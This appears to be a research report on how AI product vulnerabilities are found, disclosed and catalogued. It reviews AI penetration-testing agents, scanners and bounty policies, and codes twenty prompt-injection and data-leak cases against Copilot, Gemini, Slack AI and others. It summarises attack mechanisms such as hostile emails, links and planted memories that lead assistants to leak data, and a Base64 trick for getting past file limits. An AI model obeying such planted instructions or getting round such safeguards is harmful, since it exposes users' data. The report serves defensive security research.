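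*PenForge* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, January 2026) tested a system that creates specialised agents as it learns about a website. The system exploited 12 of 40 real web flaws (30%) without being given descriptions of them, about three times the previous best rate. The agent in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) solved 85% of web hacking exercises, against 61% for the baseline. On a training site for hackers, it broke into all eight easy and medium machines, two of three hard ones and neither of the two hardest. It also took over four of the five machines in GOAD, a practice network built to be vulnerable, for about $28.50.

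A later test on the same practice network, *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), reports 27 to 31 confirmed findings per configuration, at $2.68 to $3.63 per finding, in runs that used a harness, which is software that organises the model's work. Without a harness, Claude Opus 4.8 made only 18 findings at $8.26 each, partly because it spent money on flaws that did not exist. The study estimates that a junior tester would charge $1,200 to $2,400 for similar coverage, but cautions that the lab's deliberate weaknesses make the agents look more capable than they are.

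In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten professionals test a university network of about 8,000 machines. The university already ran a commercial vulnerability scanner every month, yet the professionals found 49 distinct flaws between them. The researchers' own agent system, ARTEMIS, came second overall, with nine valid findings out of 11 submitted.

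The study's abstract mentions the second place and a cost of $18 an hour, but these belong to different versions of ARTEMIS. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, and only 55% of its findings were valid. The $59 version made nine findings in the ten hours that counted, at about $66 each, far more than on the practice network. The study used 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer agents would probably do better.

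ARTEMIS made some mistakes that a person would easily have caught, such as reporting successful logins when the site had only sent it back to the login page. It also had trouble with graphical interfaces, and missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found behind one. But it got into an old server that the professionals had abandoned because their browsers would not open the page. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each at least once, so its main weakness seems to have been identifying where to look.

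### Scanning the source code

Source-code scanners read a program's code without sending anything to the finished product. Traditional scanners look for known patterns, such as user input that reaches a database command unchecked. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, tested two of the best known, Semgrep and CodeQL, on published flaws in OpenClaw. The researchers then wrote extra rules for AI agents, using flaws published before April 2026, and tested the rules on 217 published later:

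| Scanner | Found with standard rules | Found with added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep Pro | 47 (21.7%) | 145 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL | 30 (13.8%) | 163 (75.1%) |

A flaw counted as found if the scanner raised any warning in a file that the later fix changed, which is a generous standard. On OpenClaw's current code, each scanner with the added rules raised more than 3,400 warnings. Zhang and colleagues checked 50 and found that six were correct. At that rate, a developer would have to read about eight warnings to find a useful one.

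The added rules worked best on flaws with a recognisable form in code. Semgrep's standard rules found none of 15 flaws involving symbolic links, the technique used in GhostApproval, and the added rules found 13. The added rules did worst on incomplete blocklists, because a list with a missing entry looks like a complete one unless a person knows what it was supposed to block.

Scanners that use language models can judge some of this context. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that Semgrep's free version found none of four known flaws in ordinary web plugins, while a method using language models found three. Schneider's *Building a Security Scanner for LLM Apps* describes a Promptfoo tool that traces where a model's input comes from and what the program does with its output. Promptfoo tested it on code changes that had introduced known CVEs. It flagged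 Vanna.AI, which ran model-written code, and LangChain.js, which ran model-written database commands.

The scanner did not at first report a similar flaw in LlamaIndex, a library that turns questions into database commands. It had detected the problem but left it out because many teams restrict such commands in the database itself. When Promptfoo instructed it not to assume such restrictions, it reported the flaw. The vendor chose these examples, and Schneider gives no overall detection rate.

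A scanner can also run the program to check a suspected flaw. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first maps the routes by which outside text could reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command. A language model then writes a test for each route and puts it into a realistic conversation of up to five turns, and the system checks whether the agent did something it shouldn't. AgentLens found 15 of 20 known OpenClaw flaws with no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the model it uses, was also tried on its own three times, and found no flaws in the first attempt and two in each of the others.

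AgentLens also found 44 flaws in five open-source coding agents, including Cline and Goose, and took about 40 minutes per agent. Twelve have received CVE numbers. Several of these require an attacker to plant text in a project's README or coding guidelines, so some vendors might call them the user's own risk, as Cursor did with hostile repositories.

To use AgentLens, a tester needs the agent's source code and a copy to run. Outsiders have both for open-source agents, but only the vendor could run such a test in full on Microsoft 365 Copilot or Gemini.

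### What someone still has to give the agent

Much of the work in the earlier cases was trial and error. Aim Labs searched Microsoft's allowed servers for one that would pass on a request, and Varonis found CoSnitch by questioning Copilot about its own refusals. AI agents can now do much of this. CodeWall's agent worked out a hidden database command from error messages, and Cato used agents to refine the ReLeak attacks, though its researchers had given the agents a target and a way in.

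Agents also need a reliable way to tell whether they have succeeded. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a 2025 talk on the work of the security company XBOW, Dolan-Gavitt explains why with a medical example. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is right 99% of the time. Among a million people, the test detects 99 of the 100 who are ill but also flags 9,999 healthy people, so only about 1% of positive results are real. Flaws are rare too, so a model that is usually right about them still produces mostly false alarms.

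XBOW uses ordinary software to check each finding from its agents. For some flaws, such as a page that runs an attacker's script, the software can confirm the effect from outside. For others, the tester plants a secret string where no attacker should be able to read it, and the agent has to retrieve it. With these checks, XBOW's agents reported 174 flaws in publicly available software. In almost half of them, a web page runs a script contained in a link.

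Dolan-Gavitt lists flaws that let one user see another's data among those that are inherently difficult to validate automatically. To check for them, XBOW has a person plant a secret, for example in another user's private profile. The attack on Slack AI falls into this group because testing for it takes two accounts.

The flaws an agent can find also depend on the access and setup it has. The attack on Lilli needed no account, but Lin and colleagues gave every participant in the university test a student-level login. An agent looking for EchoLeak would need the kind of tenant, mailbox, browser and server that Aim Labs used. With all of these, it might well find a similar attack.

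An agent with a command line could set up some of what these tests need by installing a coding agent, cloning a project or starting a server. But a second employee's mailbox or a logged-in browser has to come from an owner who agrees to the test. Using either without permission would be a real attack.

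## Who finds and publishes these flaws

Testing an assistant with a second mailbox, a logged-in browser and a server takes time and money. Those who have done it include independent researchers, small companies that sell AI security, research teams at larger security companies, university groups and the vendors' own staff. There seems to be no complete count of AI product flaws by who found them, only a few partial ones, and each group has its own reasons for publishing some flaws and leaving out others.

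### Independent researchers and the Month of AI Bugs

Johann Rehberger, who attacked ChatGPT's plugins and the memories of ChatGPT and Gemini, is probably the most prolific individual. In August 2025 Rehberger published a report a day as "The Month of AI Bugs". According to Willison's *The Summer of Johann* (2025), by mid-August the reports covered ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules and several other tools. A later conference paper, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), gives a total of more than two dozen previously unknown flaws. The attacks it describes start with indirect prompt injection, so a tester had to plant text where the agent would read it.

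Rehberger paid for some of this testing himself, and one title listed in Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* mentions spending $500 to test Devin, a coding agent. According to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), vendors had already fixed many of the flaws, but the project also aimed to expose vendors that did not respond.

Researchers can wait months for a fix. Rehberger reported the main flaw behind Copirate 365, the attack on Microsoft's assistant, on 16 October 2025. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* records that Microsoft reproduced it on 12 November, awarded a bounty on 17 December and finished the fix on 5 March 2026, 140 days after the report. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026) records that Håkon Måløy, who publishes on a personal blog, gave Microsoft 90 days over an attack that spreads through Word documents, then extended the period twice, to 144 days.

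### Companies that sell protection

Noma, PromptArmor and Zenity are small companies whose products protect AI systems. Aim Security, which included Aim Labs, was another. Varonis, Tenable and Check Point are larger, and their researchers study AI assistants alongside other software. Publishing a flaw is also advertising for both kinds of company. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* appears on a page with links to the company's prices and a demo booking. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes an agent that leaked credit card details and booked a trip for $0, then lists five practices for securing agents.

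Memorable names and claims to be first make better advertising. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes a malicious document that lets an attacker send prompts to the victim's Copilot, read the answers and decide what to ask next. Lahav, who works for the data security company Rubrik, calls it the first publicly documented case of "remote prompt execution". But Varonis' Reprompt attack, published in January 2026, also made Copilot take further commands from an attacker after one click, so the claim seems to depend on how narrowly the term is defined. A writer at Office 365 for IT Pros admitted to distrusting security researchers because of overhyped reports.

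Hype mostly distorts how new or dangerous a flaw sounds. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the flaw exists, since vendors have confirmed many of these flaws by fixing them. The commercial motive probably has more effect on which results go unpublished. A company gains little by announcing that it attacked a product for a month and failed, so the published attacks, like the break-ins CodeWall chose to describe, don't show how often such attempts succeed.

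### University groups

Academic studies more often give the number of products tested. Luo and colleagues, for example, reported that 16 of 18 integration platforms had account-linking flaws. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), a study of agents that handle email, gives figures for what happened after its authors reported their findings:

| Kind of vendor | Told | Acknowledged the risk |
|---|---|---|
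| Frameworks for building agents | 4 | 4 |
| Email agent applications | 63 | 18 |

The study reports that the whole effort resulted in 16 CVE numbers, so counting them would leave out most of the 67 vendors. The flaws with CVE numbers were still unfixed at publication, so the authors withheld the numbers to avoid directing attackers to those flaws.

### The partial counts

CVE records often credit a finder, and *SoK* (2026) uses those credits to measure how frequently AI finds flaws in software of every kind. Of 304,028 records published since 2018, about 2,600, or 0.9%, name a system built on a language model as the finder. The count does not break down human finders by employer or separate out flaws in AI products.

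HackerOne runs bug bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders who report flaws. It reported that valid AI findings rose by 210% in 2025 and valid reports of prompt injection by 540%. It also counted 1,121 customer programs with AI in scope, a rise of 270%, though HackerOne's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* defines that group more loosely, as programs that had AI in scope or had received a valid AI report. Because the number of programs grew faster than AI findings, much of the increase in findings may come from more companies accepting such reports. HackerOne sells these programs, and its figures cover only its own customers.

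Security companies found most of the well-known Copilot attacks, but Microsoft's advisories credit a different mix of finders. Of four advisories for Copilot flaws published between March and August 2026, three credit a Microsoft employee, three credit a person listed without an employer, and one credits a security company. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* names only an employee. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26164 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* names the same employee and someone who uses the name 0xSombra. Microsoft (2026) credits only Spandan Pokhrel for the flaw published in March.

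The remaining advisory covers the flaw that Varonis named CoSnitch. Microsoft credits Varonis' Lior Adar, Pokhrel, and a Microsoft employee, but does not state who found it first or whether all three used the same route. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* attributes the discovery to Varonis, which had published an account of it. Four advisories are too few to estimate proportions, but they show that individuals and vendor staff can be easy to overlook in a record built from blog posts and news.

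### What vendors will accept and pay for

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outsiders. They took the vendors from product lists by the research company Gartner, then searched company websites, bounty platforms and the web for each vendor's policy. They found no reporting channel for 96 (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws.

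The 48 policies differ most on failures of the model itself. The figures below count the policies that explicitly accept or exclude each kind of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Accept | Exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, and a vendor that does not mention AI may still accept a report. Cursor, for instance, had patched AI flaws although its policy did not mention them. The most common reasons for exclusion were that a report showed no real security impact (eight vendors) or described expected behaviour (seven). Five vendors objected that the results could not be reproduced reliably. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible.

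Microsoft ran a bounty program for Microsoft 365 Copilot from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in a hacking event. Microsoft offered up to $30,000 for the worst code injection flaws and up to $8,000 for critical flaws that disclose information, the category of most of the Copilot attacks. Its rules list several kinds of report that typically earn nothing:

- prompt injection with no security impact on anyone but the attacker
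- leaks of the system prompt
- flaws in agents that users built insecurely
- kinds of flaw for which Microsoft is already investigating a broad fix
- flaws that Microsoft resolves by updating its documentation

Microsoft also applies the first two exclusions in its general Copilot bounty. An attack such as EchoLeak, in which an outsider uses an email to take a victim's data, would still qualify unless Microsoft considered it part of a problem it was already working on.

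Bounty rules favour attacks with a victim and an attacker, which an ordinary endpoint scan cannot set up. Bounty hunters therefore have little reason to spend time on jailbreaks, harmful answers and leaked system prompts, so fewer of these reach the public record as vulnerabilities. These are also the flaws a scan is best at triggering, because one account and a chat are enough.

### Four Copilot reports that Microsoft refused

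A January 2026 dispute over this boundary concerned four issues that security engineer John Russell had reported in Copilot. TecnetOne, a security company, lists them as direct and indirect prompt injection that exposed the system prompt, a way around the limits on file types, and commands that ran in Copilot's isolated Linux environment. Russell got a forbidden file past the limits by converting it to Base64, submitting it as plain text and having Copilot rebuild it.

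Microsoft closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to HackingPassion, a personal blog. Microsoft reasoned that the behaviour crossed no security boundary, affected only the user's own session and gave no access to unauthorised data or higher permissions. Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same inputs, so the fault lay in Microsoft's checks rather than in an unavoidable limit of language models.

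Russell's comparison is a good answer to the claim that the behaviour is unavoidable, but it doesn't answer Microsoft's main point, because a user who gets around a limit on their own files has not harmed anyone else. According to TecnetOne's summary, OWASP takes a similar view of system prompts and considers exposing one a vulnerability only if the prompt contains secrets or the product relies on it to enforce security.

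Microsoft can rate a sandbox flaw as more serious when the attack starts with an outsider. In 2025 Eye Security found a way to run code with system-level access in Copilot's sandbox. Windows Report's *Security Flaw in Microsoft Copilot Enterprise Let Attackers Run Code, Now Patched* reports that Microsoft rated this a medium risk and paid no bounty. Cato's later attack through Copilot's code interpreter also ran code in a sandbox, but it began with an outsider's email, and Microsoft scored that flaw 8.6.

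At least three of Russell's four issues needed only a chat, so an endpoint scan could have triggered them. Whether it would have found flaws depends on whose definition of a flaw one accepts. In its first reply to PromptArmor, Slack also described the behaviour as intended, but there the attacker could obtain another person's secret.

### Flaws fixed before anyone outside sees them

Even an accepted flaw becomes public only if somebody reports or announces it. A vendor that finds and repairs a weakness by scanning a product before release has no customers to notify. The flaws that outsiders later find in that product are the ones the vendor's scan missed. This is a form of publication bias, a systematic difference between the results people publish and those they don't.

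The size and even the direction of the bias depend on how well the vendor's other tests work. Suppose a product starts with 100 flaws, 60 of which scans could find. The vendor removes 50 of those 60 through scanning and 20 of the other 40 through manual testing. Of the 30 flaws left for outsiders to find, 20 (67%) are beyond scanning, compared with 40% of the original flaws. If manual testing had removed 36 of the 40, only 4 of the 14 remaining flaws (29%) would be beyond scanning. The public record overstates the share of flaws beyond scanning only if scanning removes a larger share of the flaws it can find than other testing removes of the rest.

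That condition is plausible, because a vendor can easily repeat a scan for every release, while tests with several accounts take more work. Bounty rules probably skew the record in the same direction. Neither factor affects whether endpoint scanning would have found a particular flaw. Exploiting EchoLeak required an email, so scanning would have missed it however often Microsoft had scanned Copilot.

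The best evidence of what a vendor finds internally comes from Microsoft. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. They say PyRIT helped the team move from fully manual probing to testing supported by automation, and find serious flaws faster. They do not report how many flaws the team found, how many of those it found using PyRIT, or how many Microsoft fixed.

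Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases. Four involved sending prompts or images to a model or chatbot: a jailbreak hidden in an image, a model prompted to run a phone scam, replies to users in distress, and gender bias in generated pictures. A scanner could have sent much of this input, although people had to judge some of the results. For the bias test, the team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. The fifth was an ordinary web flaw in a video service, which the team found by scanning the services behind the product and uploading a specially made video file.

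The cases are consistent with the idea that internal testing removes many failures that a scan could find. But the team chose them to illustrate lessons, and most are content failures, which would rarely receive a CVE number.

The same account describes an internal find that a scan would probably have missed. Microsoft's testers used prompts in less common languages to learn the names of a product's internal functions, planted instructions that made the product write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. They wrote the prompts by hand. They also used indirect injection to steal private data in several other operations, on products the account does not name. So the public record also omits some flaws that scanning would miss. The paper appeared in January 2025, the month Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, and its introductory example is a scammer's email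 to an assistant that summarises mail. Microsoft evidently knew about this kind of attack, but its product was still vulnerable to EchoLeak.

System cards, the documents that AI companies publish with new models, give more numbers, but the browser results in Anthropic's September 2026 card are success rates for prepared attacks. They don't show how many separate flaws the company found and fixed before release, or which of those an endpoint scan would have caught.

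Some vendors publish flaws that their own staff find. The Copilot advisory that credits only an employee says that customers need to do nothing and that the record exists "to provide further transparency". But it doesn't explain how the employee found the flaw, and it covers a product already in use.

Vendors may say little about how they fixed a flaw, even after an outside report. In 2024 Rehberger asked Microsoft how it had repaired an earlier Copilot flaw so that others could learn from it, and got no response, according to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*. Microsoft rated Zenity's 2025 attack on a Copilot Studio agent critical and stopped it within two months, but did not explain the fix. In the account republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, Zenity inferred from its own tests that a filter now blocked the text used in the attack. Before the Copirate talk, Rehberger retried an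 attack on the consumer version of Copilot and found that the product now blocked the attack document. Microsoft replied that it had reproduced the attack a few months earlier but no longer could. Rehberger thinks new filters or guardrails most likely explain the change.

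## The cases sorted by access, environment and instrumentation

Public records of AI flaws usually describe how the attack works and what an attacker needs, but seldom what the finder needed, which can be quite different. An attacker could use BodySnatcher without a ServiceNow account, but Aaron Costello worked it out using an administrator's account. Whether a scan could have found a flaw depends on what the finder needed, and the usual classifications include little information about that.

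### What ATLAS, CWE and OWASP record

ATLAS, run by the American research organisation MITRE, is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It breaks each attack into techniques and groups them by tactic, the attacker's purpose at that point, such as gaining access or stealing data. MITRE ATLAS (2026) stores each case study as a sequence of these techniques. One case concerns MathGPT, an app that had a language model write and run programs to solve maths problems. Its nine steps start with reading about known prompt attacks and later include harmless test prompts, a prompt that revealed the app's API key, and one that made the app hang.

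The tactic "AI Model Access" comes closest to recording access. It ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to ordinary use of a product that contains the model, but it describes the adversary's access during the attack rather than during discovery. Some steps mention a discovery. In one case, researchers noticed that Proofpoint's email filter left its model's scores in message headers, then sent many emails to collect the scores. The steps have no field for details about discovery, so these appear only if whoever wrote up the case included them.

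MITRE ATLAS listed 33 case studies in September 2025 (*Updates*, 2025). A project with industry partners produced more than 20 new ones, according to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026). ATLAS also labels each technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. These labels grade the evidence that a technique works, regardless of the set-up that produced it.

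CVE records classify the fault itself. The CVE Program's format requires a product, a version, a description, a reference and a problem type, which is usually a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of kinds of software fault. Optional fields cover the configuration an exploit requires, the source of the discovery, and credits, which can name the tools used to find the flaw. These fields can record part of how a flaw was found, but vendors can leave them empty, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak. GCVE's copy of that record lists the weakness as CWE-74, a general category for injection, and its 16-word description doesn't mention email.

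Even the finder's name is often missing from vulnerability records. *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records* (Syed, 2026) checked all 4,889 CVE records published in a two-week window and found credits in 2,294 (46.9%). None of Microsoft's 438 records or GitHub's 570 had any. Both companies name finders on their advisory web pages, so anyone who codes cases from the machine-readable records alone misses those names. Syed also traced 43 records with credits into the US National Vulnerability Database, whose format has no credits field, and the credits were missing from all 43.

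OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications* sorts by risk, with categories such as prompt injection, supply chain, and excessive agency (giving a model more freedom or permissions than is safe). *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) applies these categories to 100 GitHub security advisories. It puts 44 under supply chain, 20 under excessive agency and 18 under prompt injection, and gives 37 more than one label. No advisory fell under system prompt leakage or misinformation.

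Those two categories are among the easiest for an endpoint scan to test, because the evidence is in the reply. Shifat and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from what people report, which would fit the bounty rules that exclude such findings. They also had to read the documentation of 133 software packages to find out which ones involved a language model, because GitHub's advisory format does not record that either.

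### Studies that have coded AI disclosures

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have sorted AI disclosures by what the finder needed. The nearest in scale is a catalogue of 487 events involving AI agents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source, including CVE records, researchers' blogs and court documents. They collected 602 candidates, merged 115 duplicates, and required a quotation from a source for every record. One field gives the route by which the event became public:

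| Route to disclosure | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The route shows that researchers were behind at least the 285 records in the last two rows, but it doesn't show whether they worked from one account or controlled a whole test company. The field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487 records. The catalogue also leaves out text-only jailbreaks, which scans find most easily, unless a concrete security or safety control failed.

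Kumar and colleagues warn against treating their counts as rates, because the counts depend on who publishes. The largest single source, Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, none of them with real harm. Kumar and colleagues disclose as a conflict of interest that their employer sells agent-security products.

They also use the catalogue to identify what a test suite leaves out, which is close to asking what a scan would miss. InjecAgent is a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which a tool returns text containing an attacker's instructions. Its cases correspond to three of the catalogue's twelve kinds of system. They all involve an attacker, so the benchmark tests none of the 92 failures that happened without one.

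Three other studies from 2026 code related information. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, keeps a ledger that records the test environment of each cited source. That is almost the environment column needed here, but Matsuoka chose the sources for an argument about dormant attacks and intends the ledger to expose judgement calls, not to support statistics. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) codes whether the vendor, another organisation or an individual found each CVE, and credits the vendor only when there is explicit evidence.

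The dataset in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) has 41 flaws whose exploitation involves the model and 75 other flaws in AI software. A scanner's prompts are unlikely to expose the second group, because the model takes no part in those flaws. The dataset was built to test automated repair, so its proportions don't show how common each group is.

### A scheme for coding the finder's test

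The scheme below uses the terms access, environment and instrumentation as before, each with a closed list of values:

| Column | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Public | Addresses or files that anyone can reach |
| | One account | A single ordinary account, licensed if necessary |
| | Two accounts | Accounts that can see different things |
| | Installed copy | The product running on the tester's own computer |
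| | Administrator | Control of the system or project in which the product runs |
| Environment | Nothing added | The product as the vendor or operator serves it |
| | Seeded content | Text or a file placed where the product will read it |
| | Live client | A signed-in browser or app that opens a link or page, or displays the answer |
| | Prepared machine | A computer with a particular project folder or package on it |
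| Instrumentation | Reply | Whatever the product sends back |
| | Server log | The log of a server the tester controls |
| | Changed state | A record, file, device or account outside the chat |
| | Local monitor | Traffic, processes or code examined on the tester's computer |

A coder applies these rules:

1. Code what a test of the published flaw could not do without, and ignore anything else the finder happened to have.
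2. Give access one value, the lowest in the list that applies. Mailboxes, devices and services that a user has connected count as part of the account.
3. Give environment as many values as the test needs, and give instrumentation the one that shows the harm.
4. Where the finder's report is silent, infer the value from how the attack works and mark it as inferred.

The verdict comes from the four questions about input, precondition, effect and detector. A case that passes all four is findable, and "out of reach" and "unrecognised" keep their earlier meanings. A live client is part of the input if the attack arrives through it, as a link or an extension. If the client only displays the answer, it affects whether a scan could see the harm.

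### Twenty cases

The coding is original to this report, and no second person has checked it. The cases were chosen because they bear on what scans miss, with at least one from each group of products and attacks. The shares are therefore not rates for AI flaws in general, and 17 out of 20 does not estimate the proportion that a scan would miss.

| Case | Access | Environment | Instrumentation | Verdict |
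|---|---|---|---|---|
| PluginLab account codes | Two accounts (inferred) | Live client | Local monitor | Out of reach |
| Slack AI | Two accounts | Seeded content | Server log | Out of reach |
| EchoLeak | One account | Seeded content, live client | Server log | Out of reach |
| SearchLeak | One account | Live client | Server log | Out of reach |
| CoSnitch | One account | Live client | Reply (inferred) | Out of reach (disputable) |
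| ReLeak, code interpreter | One account | Seeded content | Server log | Out of reach |
| Gemini, calendar invitation | One account | Seeded content | Changed state | Out of reach |
| Gemini Cloud Assist, planted log entry | Administrator | Seeded content | Reply | Out of reach |
| Gemini, browsing tool | One account | Nothing added | Server log (inferred) | Unrecognised |
| SpAIware | Installed copy | Seeded content, live client | Server log | Out of reach |
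| Gemini, delayed memory | One account | Seeded content | Reply | Out of reach |
| Comet, Reddit comment | Installed copy | Seeded content, live client | Changed state | Out of reach |
| ClaudeBleed | Installed copy | Live client | Changed state | Out of reach |
| MCPoison | Installed copy | Prepared machine | Local monitor | Out of reach |
| BodySnatcher | Administrator | Nothing added | Changed state | Out of reach |
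| ForcedLeak | Administrator (inferred) | Seeded content, live client | Server log | Out of reach |
| LiteLLM releases | Installed copy | Prepared machine | Local monitor | Out of reach |
| Lilli, database injection | Public | Nothing added | Reply | Out of reach |
| Lenovo's Lena | Public | Live client | Server log | Unrecognised |
| Copilot system prompt (Russell) | One account (inferred) | Nothing added | Reply | Findable |

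The counts by column are:

| Access | Cases | Environment | Cases | Instrumentation | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 8 | Seeded content | 9 | Server log | 8 |
| Installed copy | 5 | Live client | 9 | Reply | 5 |
| Administrator | 3 | Nothing added | 4 | Changed state | 4 |
| Public | 2 | Prepared machine | 2 | Local monitor | 3 |
| Two accounts | 2 | | | | |

The environment counts add up to 24 for 20 cases because four cases needed both seeded content and a live client. The verdicts are 17 out of reach, two unrecognised and one findable. The findable case is a report that Microsoft declined to treat as a vulnerability.

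Ten of the 20 cases needed only public access or one ordinary account, which a scanner can also have, but a scanner still could not have found seven of them. In six of those seven, the attack arrived in planted content or a link. In the seventh, Lilli, anyone could reach the faulty address, but the attack consisted of altered web requests, which a prompt scanner doesn't send.

### CoSnitch coded two ways

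Varonis found CoSnitch partly by asking Copilot why it would not run a prompt from a link, and the finished attack used malicious links. The classification depends on whether the person classifying the case records the attack or the conversation that led to it.

A coder who records the attack lists the access as one account and the environment as a live client. An endpoint scan can't send a victim a link or observe it opening in a signed-in browser, so it can't find this vulnerability.

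A coder who records the conversation lists the access as one account and the environment as having nothing added. A multi-turn scanner could have held much the same conversation and marked it as a pass, so the coder classes the case as unrecognised.

Both codings are defensible, and the second describes the discovery more accurately. The table uses the first because testing the published flaw requires the links (rule 1), and because finding a weakness or clue that a flaw depends on does not count as finding the flaw. With the second coding, the totals would be 16 out of reach, three unrecognised and one findable.

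### Reports that leave out the set-up

Five entries in the table are inferences. The PluginLab entry lists a second account because a tester has to know whose repositories should appear. The administrator's access for ForcedLeak is less certain. Somebody had to switch on the web form and the agent in the test system, but the finder could have borrowed a system that a customer had already set up.

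Other published cases would be harder to classify, such as LayerX's forged request to ChatGPT and the Copilot flaw that Microsoft credits only to its own employee. Vendors and researchers sometimes have good reason to withhold details, since a full account of the set-up can help attackers before every customer has a fix.

No common format has fields for this information. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts and concluded that there is no security reporting standard for AI agents. Its proposed list covers the messages an agent received, what it read from and wrote to memory, where outside data came from, which tools it could use and which it did use, and whose identity it used for each call. The list is for incidents, in which an attack has already happened.

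A researcher's report with the same details would be enough to fill in most of the environment column and much of the access column, but it would leave out how the finder observed the effect. EchoLeak's trace would show an answer containing an image, but the proof that data had left was in Aim Labs' server log.

Pustozerova and colleagues also point out that a full log can expose confidential data, and that investigators need not publish everything they keep. For coding purposes, a finder could state the type of account and the kind of log without publishing any of the log's contents.

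### Would two coders agree?

Two people who apply the scheme separately will sometimes disagree, as CoSnitch shows. Researchers often measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

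If two coders give the verdicts in the table and differ only on CoSnitch, they agree on 19 of 20 cases, so *p*ₒ is 0.95. Both put nearly every case out of reach, so they would agree on about 70% of cases by chance, and kappa is 0.83. If one of them also calls the Copilot system prompt unrecognised, because an outside scanner has no copy of the real prompt to compare, kappa falls to 0.67. In such a lopsided sample, a few disputed cases can change kappa a lot. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided labels, would be 0.94 and 0.88 in these two situations.

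Published studies show a similar spread. The two annotators of Shifat and colleagues' 100 advisories had a kappa of 0.76 and an AC1 of 0.95 before they settled their differences. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews 85 papers, and a second reviewer independently coded 15 papers. It reports 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.88 on vulnerability type, and 98% and 0.93 on paper type. Neither 94% nor 98% is a possible share of 15, so the review must have counted more than one decision per paper.

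Kumar and colleagues report no agreement figure because their second reviewer could see the first reviewer's labels while checking all 487 records. They rightly decline to call this independent coding. A fair test of the present scheme would have someone who had not seen the table classify the cases from the finders' reports and the rules. Disagreement seems most likely over access in the enterprise cases, and over whether a client delivers an attack or only displays its result.

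### What a better-equipped scanner would reach

The verdicts assume a scanner much as it ships. Suppose its owner adds one or more of these:

- **A second account:** another ordinary user of the same product.
- **Seeded content:** the ability to send an email, publish a page or upload a file, then ask the question that brings it up.
- **A listening server:** a server whose log the scanner reads, and the ability to follow links in replies.
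- **A live client:** a signed-in browser or app in which the scanner can open links, load an extension and display answers.

The owner is a company testing its own systems, so the scanner has whatever other access a case requires.

| Added to the scanner | Out of reach | Unrecognised | Findable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Second account | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Listening server | 17 | 1 | 2 |
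| Live client | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Seeded content | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Seeded content and listening server | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| All four | 5 | 3 | 12 |

Seeded content brings the most cases within reach, seven of the 17: EchoLeak, ReLeak, ForcedLeak, SpAIware, the calendar invitation, the planted log entry and the delayed memory attack. A live client brings three within reach, or two if CoSnitch is coded the other way. Recoding any single case would not change this order.

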